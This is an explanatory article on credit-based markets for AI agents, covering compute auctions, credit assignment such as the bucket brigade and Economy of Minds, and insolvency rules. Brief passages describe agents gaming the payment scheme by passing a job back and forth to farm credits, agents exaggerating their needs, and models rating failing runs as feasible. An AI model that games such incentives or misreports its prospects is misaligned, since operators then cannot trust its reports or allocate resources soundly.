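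In *Spawn*, programs used more machines when prices were low and fewer when prices were high, but only because Waldspurger and colleagues had written them to spend all their funding. When a new program doubled the total funding on six machines, the price doubled from $0.0033 to $0.0067 per second. Programs that spend all their funding will produce that result no matter how much the compute is worth to them.

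### Earlier compute markets

*Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2008) identifies Sutherland's 1968 token auction as the earliest known compute market. The auction sold future blocks of time on Harvard's PDP-1, which served one person at a time. The price followed demand, and the auction avoided the regular swings in use that tend to come with monthly allocations.

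Researchers did not study pricing for long, and turned instead to keeping shared machines in use. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005), blame the complexity of the pricing schemes relative to their benefit, and the fact that most shared machines had one owner and cooperative users.

*Spawn*, built at Xerox, sold time on idle workstations. Each machine auctioned its next slice of time, typically 60 seconds, and the winner paid the second-highest bid, or nothing if nobody else had bid. A program could stay on a machine as long as it could pay the going price, after which the software ended it permanently. A test program spread over up to nine machines ran at about 90% of the ideal speed, and most of the loss came from record-keeping and a shared file server. On 64 simulated machines, three programs with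 funding in the ratio 3:2:1 received time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. Time therefore followed funding closely, but administrators set most of the funding, so the experiment did not test whether bidding directs compute to its most valuable use.

Prices in repeated auctions were unstable. With three bidders receiving $1, $2 and $3 per auction, the price of a time slice ranged from $3 to $8 and averaged $6, the bidders' combined income per auction. Waldspurger and colleagues concluded that a machine could skip the auction and divide its time in proportion to funding. This would give the same average result with a stable price and fewer messages. Lai's simulated market uses the same kind of rule but lets users choose how much to spend at each moment.

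Shneidman and colleagues observed in 2005 that markets for computing resources had never had a real field test, and that their designers had often created the competition for machines artificially. They expected users to find markets difficult, because people can't easily predict what a job will need or say what four hours of processor time is worth to them a week before a deadline. With a market, a community must also decide openly whether it wants the greatest total benefit or something else, such as protection for small projects. Many users may prefer first come, first served because it is easier. The researchers still favoured trying markets where many self-interested parties compete for scarce machines, and they suggested using real money because invented currencies need constant management.

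Several of the same researchers ran such trials. Bellagio allocated machines on PlanetLab, a worldwide research network, for six months, and Mirage, which allocated a network of sensors, was still in use in 2008. Both divided the winners' payments among all accounts in preset shares, so users who stayed away at busy times could save up for later. Both also taxed savings above a baseline. AuYoung and colleagues call the deployments mostly successful, but the way the auctions scheduled future time made the system unusable for some users and let others manipulate it. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, about auctions on the same kinds of network, reports that some users would not or could not accept the uncertainty of an auction. Its remedy was to let them buy immediately at a higher price.

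An organization that owns all its computers can still use prices to allocate them. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes a market for Google's computing clusters in which users bid for long-term quotas. A simulated clock auction raises prices until demand fits supply, and sets one price for everybody. Because the market sells quotas and does not schedule individual jobs, users only need to bid occasionally. *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* proposes giving programs that move between computers a budget of scarce currency to buy resources from their hosts. One purpose of the budget is to limit the damage a program could do by trying to overload its hosts.

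### What differs for language-model agents

Some of the old obstacles are smaller now. Software can place bids that a person would find too tedious, and a credit economy sets a reward for each job, so an agent does not have to invent a value for an hour of computing. But the operator sets that reward and already knows it. The agent can add an estimate of its chance of success and its remaining costs, which the models tested by Lin and colleagues judged too optimistically. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of finishing a 300-credit report but believes it has an 80% chance. Ignoring other costs, it would bid up to 240 credits for compute worth 60 to it, and outbid an agent with a 90% chance at a 200-credit job, whose compute is worth 180. Repeated losses will eventually reduce what the overconfident agent can bid, but a scheduler can make the same correction sooner by checking each agent's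 past forecasts against its results.

Who owns the agents matters at least as much. An operator that runs every agent itself is much like the owners of shared machines in the 1960s, when pricing seemed more trouble than it was worth. If its agents exaggerate their needs, it can audit them or change their instructions, which PlanetLab's administrators could not do to their users. A marketplace with agents from many owners is closer to the conditions under which Shneidman and colleagues thought markets were worth trying.

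The supply of compute is also more flexible than in earlier markets, which divided a fixed set of machines. An operator that buys tokens from a provider can usually buy more at the listed price. In the example with three agents, the operator would buy a third slot if it cost less than 40 credits, and no agent would need to outbid another. Auctions are useful mainly where capacity is fixed, as it is on hardware the operator owns or under a provider's limit on requests per minute.

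## Paying agents for their part in a joint result

Deciding what each agent has earned when several finish a job together is harder than charging them for computation. Suppose one agent searches for sources, a second writes a report and a third checks it, and the customer pays 50 credits for the accepted report. An equal split would pay an agent that did nothing as much as the others. Giving everything to the checker, which handed in the result, would leave the other two without income. The operator could instead estimate what the job would have earned without each agent and pay that agent the difference. But if the report fails whenever any of the three is missing, the difference is the full 50 for each agent, and the operator would owe 150 credits for a job that brought in 50.

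Researchers call the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a joint result the credit-assignment problem, where "credit" means responsibility for the result. In a credit economy, the solution also determines which agents survive, because an agent that isn't paid for its useful work becomes insolvent just as a useless agent does.

### The bucket brigade

In 1985, John Holland proposed having agents pay each other, a method he called the bucket brigade. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) describes his system as a collection of simple rules, each with a condition, an action and a numerical strength. Rules whose conditions match the current situation make bids based on their strength. The highest bidders act and pay their bids to the rules that acted just before them and set up their conditions. When something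 useful happens, an outside critic adds strength to the rules that are active. A new rule with a starting amount of strength replaces any rule that goes bankrupt.

Suppose a job pays 50 credits and has one buyer for each step. Agents A, B and C bid 10, 14 and 20 credits for the right to carry out successive steps. A pays the operator because no agent acted before it. B then pays A, C pays B, and C collects the reward.

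| Agent | Pays | Receives from the next agent | Gain if the job pays 50 | Gain if it pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 14 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 20 | – | 30 | −20 |
| Total | | | 40 | −10 |

A earns 4 credits because B was willing to pay 14 to continue from where A left off, so nobody has to judge how much A's step mattered. If A's work improves and the job succeeds more often, C can afford to pay B more, and B can then pay A more. The reward passes back along the chain over many jobs.

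### Who loses when the job fails

If the customer rejects the report, A and B still make their profit and C loses 20 credits, no matter who caused the failure. For example, B gains 6 credits even if it wrote about the wrong subject.

The loss reaches B only if C or its replacement bids less. Suppose customers normally accept half the reports, so C's turn brings in 25 credits on average, and C bids 20 for it. Then B's work declines, the acceptance rate falls to 30%, and C's turn brings in only 15. If C lowers its bid to 12, it makes a small profit again, and B, which still pays 14, loses 2 credits per job. If C's bid is fixed at 20, C loses an average of 5 credits per job until the operator removes it, even though B caused the loss. B starts to lose credits only when another agent replaces C and bids less than 14.

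C can also go bankrupt through bad luck, even when every agent works well. At an acceptance rate of one half, it gains 30 credits half the time and loses 20 the other half. If it starts with 100 credits, it has about a 15% chance of eventually falling below zero, even though it earns more than A on average. A and B run no such risk because they gain 4 and 6 credits every time. An operator that gives every agent the same endowment should therefore expect to wrongly remove more agents at the end of a chain than at the start. Doubling C's endowment would cut its risk to about 3%.

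### Conservation and ownership

Kwee and colleagues criticise Holland's system for letting money appear from nothing, which can cause inflation. It can also let agents that solve nothing avoid removal. In an auction where the buyer pays the second-highest bid, the seller receives the highest, and the operator covers the difference, two agents could pass a job back and forth, each bidding 20 against a third agent's 5. Every purchase would cost 5 credits and every sale would bring in 20, so each agent would gain 15 per turn without solving anything. If the seller received exactly what the buyer paid, these trades would only move credits between the two agents, and the pair could grow richer only with credits from outside.

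According to Kwee and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber built the first systems to enforce this conservation, in 1987. Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist, added strict ownership, with one agent at a time owning the right to act. The owner collected any reward that arrived during its turn, then sold the right to the highest bidder. In Holland's system, several rules could share a payment, which might reward a rule just for being active at the right moment. A rule's bid there also depended on its accumulated strength, so rich rules had an advantage. Baum separated an agent's bid from its balance. His agents could also create children, give them some of their own money and take a share of their later profits.

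In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum claimed that prices in this system come to estimate the future reward from using an agent, and that a new agent can enter only if it is worth more than its direct competitors. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000), Baum and Durdanovic started such an economy from random computer code. It learned to solve almost all random block-stacking puzzles with goal stacks 200 blocks high. They report that competing methods managed at most 8 blocks.

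Kwee and colleagues found a later version hard to reproduce. Their own version typically stalled at stacks of 5 blocks. When they supplied five agents already known to solve the puzzle, the economy reached stacks of 20 within 800 rounds. When they then let those agents have children that were exact copies, progress slowed sharply. They suspected the cause was the rule for newcomers, which let every child outbid the working agents and so disrupt the solution.

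Another of their experiments shows that an agent's balance may be a poor guide to its importance. The task was a tiny maze that agents could solve only by storing one bit of memory. The population grew to 1,000 or more and then shrank to eight agents that together solved the maze. All eight bid 100, the size of the reward, so each paid 100, received 100 and made no profit. Their balances still ranged from about 104 to about 951 because they included profits from earlier rounds. The poorest of the eight made the last move in every solution that Kwee and colleagues list.

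### How Economy of Minds works

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. All the agents in an experiment run on the same model, which does not change during training, and differ only in their prompts (the written instructions the model receives). Each agent has a wake-up condition (the situations in which it should act), instructions for acting, a fixed bid and a balance.

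At each step, the model checks whether each agent's wake-up condition holds. Among the agents that wake up, the one with the highest bid acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the operator if it is the first to act. The last agent to act receives the reward for the finished task.

Every agent also pays rent at regular intervals, and the software removes any agent whose balance falls below zero. (The paper's pseudocode also removes agents at exactly zero.) The software periodically creates a new agent by copying a rich one with a small change to its prompt, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation. It also creates new agents by rewriting the prompts of bankrupt ones to correct what went wrong, which they call exploration. If the population is still too small, the software adds variants of the original agents.

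The first time a newcomer wakes up, it bids slightly more than the highest competing bid, and it keeps that bid permanently. If the other agents bid up to 20, the newcomer might bid 21. It therefore wins its first auction and gets at least one trial. Qi and colleagues found that this rule worked better than bids chosen by the language model, one constant bid for all agents, or bids proportional to wealth.

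Bids can approach the right level even though no agent changes its own bid. An agent loses credits and disappears if it bids more than its turn brings in. If it bids less, it makes a profit, so the software tends to copy it, giving the copy a slightly higher bid. In the earlier example, where C's turn is worth 25, its successors would enter at 21, then 22, until a higher bid would no longer be profitable. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up no more than one newcomer's premium below the value of the best agent's turn. The proof assumes that the same situation keeps recurring, that average payoffs stay the same, and that good newcomers keep arriving.

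The result concerns the level of bids and does not protect any particular good agent. A profitable agent's own copy can outbid it in every auction, after which it has no income and still owes rent. Bad luck can also remove it. The proof guarantees a profitable agent only a survival probability of at least

1 − e^(−λ*W*)

where *W* is its balance before its first win and λ depends on how its gains and losses vary. For C with 100 credits the formula gives about 81%, a little under the true figure of 85%.

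If a task bankrupts an agent during training, Economy of Minds removes the agent, restores the other agents' balances to what they were before the task, and runs the task again without the bankrupt agent, up to a limit on the number of attempts. If the rejected report had taken C below zero, A and B would have to give back their 4 and 6 credits. They would keep their profits from the earlier failures that had reduced C's balance, and C would stay removed. The reversal also cancels any payment that C made with credits it did not have. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) prevents such payments in its general version of the algorithm by capping every bid at the bidder's balance.

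### What Economy of Minds achieved

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qi and colleagues divided the work among planners, executors and verifiers, and limited each reply to between 64 and 256 tokens so that no agent could write out a long solution alone. With Llama-3.1-8B, training on 100 problems raised accuracy from 15.9% to 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single agent without the limits. But 57.0% was the best run, according to the ablation table, which compares versions of the system with parts changed or removed. The mean was 43.9%, far above the starting accuracy but eight points below the single agent. With a second model, Gemma-2-9B, the economy scored 45.1% against 44.3%, which is not an advantage if 45.1% is also a best run.

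The comparisons on other tasks were more favourable. In the table below, GEA is a method in which unrestricted agents improve by sharing experience, and OpenEvolve uses a single coding agent to repeatedly improve a program.

| Task | Mean | Best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, correct | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9%, single agent |
| Financial research, correct | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0%, single agent |
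| Scientific research, correct | 8.5% | 20.0% | GEA: mean 1.8%, best 5.0% |
| Cost of moving data between clouds | 673 | 657 | 930, OpenEvolve |

The two research tests had only 20 questions each, so one question is worth five percentage points. GEA and a system of debating agents each scored 50.0% on the financial questions, half a question below the economy's mean. The economy's best result on the scientific questions was four right answers, and GEA's was one.

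The data-transfer result is harder to attribute to a few lucky answers. The mean comes from three attempts, each starting from a program that cost about 1,035. The best of many attempts by a group of agents without market selection cost 999. The economy trained for 30 rounds and OpenEvolve for 300, although one round of the economy could include up to 22 actions.

In the fifth task, agents searched for efficient ways to run an image-recognition network on a chip. Qi and colleagues measured energy used multiplied by time taken, where lower is better. The economy averaged 39.3, compared with 43.1 for a single agent with the same model and 80.2 for DOSA, a specialised program without a language model. Most of the economy's improvement over DOSA therefore came from using a language model at all.

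### Which parts of the economy mattered

The ablations on the financial questions suggest that rewriting prompts mattered much more than the auctions. Without auctions, mean accuracy fell from 52.5% to 48.0%, less than one question out of 20. It fell to 33.5% without copies of rich agents, and to 26.0%, well below the single agent, without the repair of bankrupt agents. The balances still determined which prompts to copy or repair. That choice may have been valuable, but no variant tested this, for instance by making the same number of repairs to randomly chosen agents.

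The effect of rent is unclear. On MATH, raising rent tenfold lowered mean accuracy from 43.9% to 41.8%. Cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0%, and quadrupling them lowered it to 40.9%. These changes are small compared with the 13-point gap between the unmodified system's mean accuracy and that of its best run.

On the scientific questions, one family of executors took part in nine of the eleven successful training rounds. Rewriting expanded its prompt from four instructions to eight, adding checks such as whether there were enough equations for the unknowns. As executors began to check their own work, verifiers became active less often. An early success took ten steps and used all five roles, while a later one took three steps. But three rounds after that, another question took ten steps, two of them by verifiers. A verifier that earns nothing between such questions still pays rent,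 so charging rent can remove a specialist shortly before a task requires it.

Having more tools did not guarantee success either. Qi and colleagues added an agent with all four financial research tools to a population whose members had one each. The agent multiplied briefly, but its group then shrank back to a single agent, while two of the single-tool groups grew to between five and eight agents.

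Agents in Economy of Minds never pay for tokens. The ledger contains only bids, rewards and rent, so an agent that writes 256 tokens pays no more than one that writes 64. Wake-up judgments are also free, although each one requires a call to the model. The three-step solution just mentioned came from a population of 14 agents, so its three actions required up to 42 judgments. Credits therefore buy turns, and the results give little evidence of whether agents could cover the cost of their computation. The older Hayek machine, as rebuilt by Kwee and colleagues, did charge agents a small tax in proportion to computing time.

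Payments also stopped after training. During the tests, the software kept the agents and their bids fixed and used the auction only to decide which agent acted next.

### When agents pay for inference

Inference means running a trained model, and its cost is mostly the cost of tokens. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), an agent's gain is the next agent's bid plus any reward, minus its own bid and its inference cost. If inference costs 5 credits at each step in the three-agent chain, the gains of 4, 6 and 30 become −1, 1 and 25. The job is profitable overall, but A loses a credit every time it succeeds and will go bankrupt however good its work is, because B pays it too little.

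How much an agent pays depends on who else is bidding. After inference, C's turn in a successful job is worth 45 credits. Suppose B has paid A 14 for its own turn:

| Other bidders for the last step | C pays B | B's gain | C's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −18 | 44 |
| One that would pay up to 40 | 40 | 21 | 5 |
| An exact copy of C | 45 | 26 | 0 |

With no competitor, C can offer B almost nothing. B then has no reason to buy from A, and the chain fails. A competitor forces C to pass on most of the reward, which lets the earlier agents cover their inference costs. If the competitor is an exact copy of C, C has to pass on the whole reward, so it breaks even at best and any rent would bankrupt it.

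In 2020, Chang and colleagues proved that auctions of this kind can produce the best overall sequence of actions, but their proof relied on every agent having an exact copy. Gemp and colleagues build on this work but object that agents have no reason to enter a market where they cannot make a profit, and that no owner would duplicate its own agent. They therefore studied markets whose agents are similar but not identical.

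Their first test used simulated translators, each of which translated from one language into another. A job paid $1 when the text reached the right language, and some direct translations cost far more than going through other languages. With one translator per link, the market collapsed whether the buyer paid the seller the highest bid or the second-highest. Translators earlier in the chain earned almost nothing and went bankrupt, which left even fewer buyers for the agents before them. The market survived when the operator made up the difference between the two bids, but this subsidy cost up to $0.88 for a single sale in a job worth $1. With several translators per link, at somewhat different costs, the market found the cheap routes without a subsidy. Two per link were enough for two of the four bidding methods, and four were enough for all of them.

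The other experiments used language models to do the work and small neural networks to bid, because language models are poor at judging their own costs and chances of success. In the News Market, agents searched four separate collections of invented documents about corporate scandals, and a sales agent combined their findings into an answer. The market answered 73.4% of questions correctly, compared with 48.4% for a single agent using the same model and 78.8% for a single agent using a much larger one. It cost 0.102 cents per question, about three times as much as the smaller single agent and a tenth as much as the larger one. Nearly half of that paid for an assessor, a central model that rated how useful each agent would be at every step. The bidding agents still relied on the kind of central judgment that prices are supposed to replace.

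On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, the advantage disappeared. The market scored 85.0% and the small single agent 84.8%, but the market with the assessor cost about eight times as much.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the agents learned to bid. The figures above come from a method that lowers an agent's bid somewhat after a win and raises it after a loss. With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, accuracy was only 40.0% in the News Market and 58.0% on HotpotQA. As competition reduced profits, PPO counted small profits as failures because earlier ones had been larger, and it lowered bids that should have gone up. A capable agent can therefore lose its income through poor bidding, and its balance would look the same as if it had done poor work.

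PPO did better on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Agents bid to write, check or improve a solution, and one agent bid to submit the current answer. Work continued only while another agent outbid the submitter. PPO reached 74.8% accuracy, averaging 0.28 rounds of improvement per problem. Always doing two rounds gave 71.8%, and a model instructed to decide when to continue reached 72.6% with 0.24 rounds. The differences are statistically significant, but the measure of compute counts only rounds of improvement and leaves out the calls that checked and assessed the solutions.

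All these systems pass a job from one agent to the next, so they cannot price work that agents do side by side. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose dividing the job into separately owned goods, which agents buy, transform and resell. They report no experiments and assume a procedure for finding the prices, which are often too hard to compute. Suppose a writer would pay 40 credits for a set of sources and a data table together, but nothing for either alone. The writer's valuation sets the total but not how the two suppliers split it, which could be 20 each or 35 and 5. If each supplier spends 10 credits on computation, the one paid 5 loses 5 credits and may go bankrupt.

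## Insolvency: what happens when the credits run out

An agent can run out of credits because its work is worthless, because its customers pay too little, or because a customer has not paid yet. A rule that removes every agent with a zero balance treats these cases alike, although only some of the agents have no prospect of recovery.

### Insolvency and illiquidity

An agent is insolvent when it cannot pay its next charge and its expected earnings would not let it do so. Let *B* be its balance, *c* the next charge, *R* the income it can expect if it carries on, and *K* the cost of earning that income, including *c*. The agent is insolvent if

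*B* < *c* and *B* + *R* < *K*

If *B* is less than *c* but *B* + *R* is at least *K*, the agent is only illiquid. Suppose it has 10 credits, owes 20 a day in rent, and will receive 300 from a customer in three days. It cannot pay tomorrow's rent, but a loan of 50 credits would cover its rent until the customer pays. It could then repay the loan and have 250 left.

An agent that performs badly but still has credits is not insolvent. In the running example, an agent with 70% accuracy takes about twenty rounds to run out of credits. The operator may have good reason to remove it sooner for performing badly. Insolvency is also different from reaching a budget cap, which stops an agent even if it earns three credits for each one it spends.

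A removal threshold of zero tests only whether the agent can pay now. In the running example, even an agent with 90% accuracy is removed if it gets its first three answers wrong. On average, it would make up the missing 200 credits in four rounds, so it was only illiquid. The operator can't easily apply the full definition of insolvency, because estimating *R* requires knowing how good the agent is, which the balance was supposed to measure.

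A grace period is a cruder way to spare illiquid agents. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the vending-machine simulation, a run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The rule depends only on missed fees. The same was true in the original version, although Backlund and Petersson scored agents on net worth, including unsold stock and cash still in the machine. An agent with no cash and $300 of drinks in storage would start missing payments even though its stock was worth 150 days of fees. Ten days gives it time to sell some of the drinks. Anthropic allowed no such delay for an agent that ran a vending machine with help from Andon Labs' staff. Under its instructions, the agent was bankrupt as soon as its balance went below $0.

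For the strongest current models, the simulation's bankruptcy rule hardly matters. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the three models' average balances after a year ranged from $9,235 to $14,428, while a year's fees come to $730. Earlier models sometimes misjudged their finances. In one of Backlund and Petersson's runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread the rule as ten days without sales and announced that it was closing the business, although none of that model's runs ended with a net worth below $476. The simulation had no procedure for closing, so it kept charging the daily fee.

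### An agent one step from finishing

Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which spends 200 credits on a 20-step report and earns 300 if the customer accepts it, runs out of credits after 19 steps. The last step costs 10 credits and, if customers accept half its reports, brings in 150 on average, so the agent is illiquid. The last step is worth paying for as long as the chance of acceptance is above 1 in 30, regardless of the 190 credits already spent.

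The agent is still not worth keeping, because it loses an average of 50 credits on each report it writes from start to finish. The operator should let it finish this report but not start another.

The operator could also stop the agent now, or let it sell the unfinished report to another agent. In this example, the buyer would spend 30 credits reading the work so far and 10 on the last step, and its version would have the same chance of acceptance. The table shows the expected income from this point on, minus further costs.

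| Response | 50% chance of acceptance | 90% chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and abandon the report | 0 | 0 |
| Stop and have another agent start again | −50 | 70 |
| Lend 10 credits for the last step | 140 | 260 |
| Let the agent sell the unfinished report | 110 | 230 |

Lending produces the most, but the lender loses its 10 credits if the customer rejects the report. To break even on average, the lender needs a repayment of 20 credits when the chance of acceptance is 50%, or about 11 when it is 90%.

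Old debts can block such a loan. Suppose the agent already owes 400 credits, and all its creditors share its income in proportion to what they are owed. If the customer pays 300, a new lender with a claim of 20 would get only about 14. Since the customer rejects the work half the time, the lender would get about 7 on average, so it would refuse to lend 10. Letting the newest lender collect first solves this. The old creditors also gain, because they receive 280 credits half the time instead of nothing.

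A sale gives the agent credits immediately and passes the risk to the buyer. If the report has a 50% chance of being accepted, the unfinished version is worth up to 110 credits to the buyer. With no rival bidder, however, the price could be close to zero, as in the markets that Gemp and colleagues studied. The buyer also has to consider that the agent may be selling because the report is bad, and the customer may not want a different agent to finish it.

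All these figures assume that the agent is one step from finishing. Lin and colleagues found that models usually still rated their failing runs as feasible after spending most of the budget. An agent that always appears to need one more step could borrow 10 credits repeatedly, and each loan would look sensible by itself because the earlier ones are already spent. A cap of three loans per job would limit the loss to 30 credits.

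A loan is less risky when the agent has enough credits for the likely cost of a call but not for its reservation. If the agent is 5 credits short, the operator can add 5 credits to the hold and will usually get them back as soon as the call settles.

### From a cheaper model to deletion

Removal is only the most severe of several responses to a low or empty balance. The table lists them from mildest to most severe.

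| Response | Memory | Work in progress | Obligations to others | Unpaid costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model | Kept | Continues, perhaps less well | Quality may fall | None while the agent can pay |
| Fewer wake-ups | Kept | Slows down | Some are late | None while the agent can pay |
| Suspension | Kept while someone pays for storage | Stops | Deadlines may pass | The agent's reserve or the host covers storage |
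| Replacement by an amended copy | Whatever the operator copies | Lost unless handed over | The copy may or may not inherit them | The copy or the creditors |
| Deletion | Lost | Lost | Nobody fulfils them | The creditors |

Conway Research's *Automaton*, open-source software for agents that pay for their own servers and model calls, combines the two mildest responses. Its README defines four tiers by credit balance. In the normal tier, an agent uses a leading model and a fast heartbeat, a background program that runs scheduled checks. In the low-compute tier, it switches to a cheaper model, slows the heartbeat and drops non-essential tasks. In the critical tier, it uses the model as little as possible and looks for any source of revenue. At a balance of zero, it is "dead" and stops. In *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, Christopher (2026) also has the agent's loop stop at zero. Neither account mentions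 the one-hour grace period that people have attributed to the software, so that detail remains unconfirmed.

Switching to a cheaper model can keep an agent from running out of credits or make it run out sooner. Suppose the report-writing agent has 100 credits, too few for a 200-credit report. With a model that costs 4 credits a step, a report costs 80 credits, so the agent can complete one. Its break-even acceptance rate also falls from 67% to 27%. If its actual acceptance rate drops from 80% to 50%, its average gain rises from 40 credits a report to 70, and it should have used the cheaper model from the start. But if its acceptance rate drops to 20%, it goes from gaining an average of 40 credits a report to losing 20, and it may never earn enough to return to the better model.

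Waking less often reduces an agent's usage charges but not its rent. An agent that pays 20 credits a day in rent and 30 each time it wakes spends 140 a day if it wakes four times, so 280 credits last two days. If it wakes once a day, they last between five and six days. Waking less often suits an agent that is waiting for a payment and has nothing else to do. An agent with customers may lose them by replying too late, and an agent with no prospect of income only delays its insolvency.

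*Automaton*'s tiers depend only on the balance, so an agent that is owed 300 credits is treated the same as one with the same balance and no customers. A marketplace that locks a job's pay in advance, as *EpochX* does, could also count the locked amount, reduced by the chance that the customer will reject the work.

### Suspension with memory kept

The Internet Computer, a network that hosts programs, suspends them before their credits run out. These programs, called canisters, are mostly ordinary software and not language-model agents, but they pay for computation and storage from a prepaid balance of units called cycles. By default, a canister freezes when its balance would no longer cover 30 days of idle costs, according to Internet Computer's *Canister Settings*. Internet Computer's *Cycles management* gives an example of a canister that has about 1.5 trillion cycles and uses about 1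 billion a day when idle. It would freeze at roughly 30 billion cycles, or 2% of its current balance.

A frozen program rejects requests that would change its data but still answers read-only ones. It continues to pay for storage and for any capacity it has reserved. Anyone can add cycles to restart it, including a customer that needs it, without the owner's help. If nobody does and the cycles run out, the network permanently deletes the program's code and data and keeps only its identity, settings and the list of accounts that control it.

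Storing a suspended agent's memory costs little. RareSkills' *canisters pay for storage* gives the price of a gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) as 127,000 cycles per second, or about $5 a year and 41 cents for thirty days. A language-model agent's history is mostly text, and 100,000 tokens normally take up less than a megabyte. An operator therefore has little financial reason to delete the memory, although keeping the agent's server running could cost much more.

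Because the freezing point depends on storage costs, a program that stores more data freezes at a higher balance. In *The cycles is sufficient but frozen in advance*, Haida described a program that froze with about 0.9 trillion cycles left. The developers had set up an automatic top-up to run when the balance fell below about 1 trillion, but it could not run once the program had frozen. Another user suggested that growing memory use had raised the freezing point. At the storage price RareSkills gives, 0.9 trillion cycles would be the 30-day reserve for about 2.7 gibibytes.

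A rescue mechanism should therefore run outside the agent it rescues. Caffeine, a service that hosts apps on the Internet Computer, uses a separate system to check each program's balance and top it up when necessary.

The program's own balance covers the thirty days. Ordinary cloud companies often extend credit instead. Under Huawei Cloud's *Instance Freezing, Release, Deletion, and Unsubscription*, when a customer of one of its database services falls into arrears, the database enters a grace period, then a retention period in which it is unavailable but the data still exists. If the customer still hasn't paid, Huawei deletes the data. Huawei bears the cost of both periods if the customer never pays.

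build or die's *Autonomous AI Agents* describes a much shorter delay. On this commercial platform, each agent pays for its model calls, computing, network use and transaction fees from one deposit. As the deposit shrinks, the agent's status changes from thriving to stable, warning, critical and dying. Once it is dead, the owner has 24 hours to add money before its death becomes permanent. That helps an owner who failed to notice the low balance. An agent whose customer will pay in three days survives only if the owner advances the money.

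### Replacement, deletion and unpaid debts

An operator can also replace a bankrupt agent with an amended copy, as Qi and colleagues did by rewriting the agent's prompt. If the copy inherits the old agent's memory, it may also inherit the cause of the failure, such as a false note about what a customer wants. Starting the copy with an empty memory removes the false note, but also everything useful the old agent had learned. An operator that knows what went wrong can delete just the faulty entries, but finding them in a long history also uses tokens.

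The operator must also decide whether the copy inherits the old agent's debts. Suppose the old agent owed 400 credits and the copy receives an endowment of 1,000. If the copy pays the debts at once, it starts with 600, and in the running example two wrong answers at the start, rather than three, would remove it. If the debts disappear, an owner can escape them by letting an agent go bankrupt and starting a slightly edited copy. Other agents would soon learn to demand payment in advance.

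Deleting an agent loses the most and saves little beyond storage. The operator can still keep a record of the agent's spending and last actions, which helps to work out why it failed.

The order in which creditors are paid determines who bears the loss. Suppose an insolvent agent owes 20 credits to the operator for rent, 60 to a helper for data, and a refund of 100 to a customer who paid in advance. Its only asset is an unfinished report that another agent will buy for 60. The table shows what each creditor recovers.

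| Arrangement | Operator, owed 20 | Helper, owed 60 | Customer, owed 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the agent without selling the report | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell it and share the proceeds in proportion | 7 | 20 | 33 |
| Sell it and pay the operator first | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| Sell it, with the customer's 100 locked until acceptance | 15 | 45 | 100 |

Locking the payment protects the customer completely and leaves more for the others, but the agent then needs more credits of its own to finish the job. If the operator collects first, the helper loses 45 credits on work it did properly, which could make it insolvent too. A host that takes payment in advance, as the Internet Computer does, has few unpaid bills, so most of the losses fall on customers and other agents.

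### What developers report

The public evidence on agents that have to pay their own costs consists mostly of developers' claims and single cases. On an undated page on Product Hunt, a site for new products, the maker of the platform *build or die* announced that 13 of its first 23 agents had died. One of them spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week. The post does not give the agents' deposits, ages or earnings, so readers cannot tell whether the 13 did poor work or their owners just stopped paying.

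The ten survivors may not have earned enough to cover their costs either. The platform puts the total cost of a lightly active agent with a small model at $3 to $15 a month, so its $5 signup bonus could keep one running for ten days to seven weeks with no income. According to the maker, one agent had money but could not find it for the first 30 seconds, and acted as if it were broke. It built a service offering trading signals at $0.02 a call and emailed another agent to sell it. This cost $0.47, which would take 24 sales to recover.

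In the blog post *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, the AI agent samiopenlife reports a compute budget of $30 a day and one paid contract, for a bot, in the second week. The contract's $50 would cover less than two days of computation. The agent also lists five other attempts to find readers or work, all of which had failed within 40 days. Two publishing platforms banned or suspended it, a third limited how much it could post, one job market rejected all its bids, and another never produced any jobs.

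Nobody has independently verified the figures, but the agent appears to be one of those in *OpenLife*. The post advertises a $5 collection of six essays, which fits the first outside sale in that experiment. If it is the same agent, the earlier $50 probably came from a task the experimenters set.

This agent would have been insolvent almost from the start if it had relied on its own earnings. It kept running for 79 days because somebody renewed its budget every day, so its survival doesn't show that it could support itself.

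Curiosity about such agents can also bring in a little money. In September 2026, the philosopher Henry Shevlin made public an email from an agent "about 12 days old" seeking freelance work to pay for its tokens. Bronsdon read about it and then made the payment described in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (2026). At the blogging agent's rate of spending, $8 would last a little over six hours.

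## Choosing the threshold for removal

Even if every agent has a fixed accuracy, so that its results vary only through luck, an operator that removes agents by their balance can remove one worth keeping (a false removal) or take too long to remove a bad one. The detection delay is the time from an agent's decline to its removal, or from its creation if it was bad from the start. Allowing for more bad luck before removing an agent reduces false removals but lengthens the delay.

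### Ruin by bad luck

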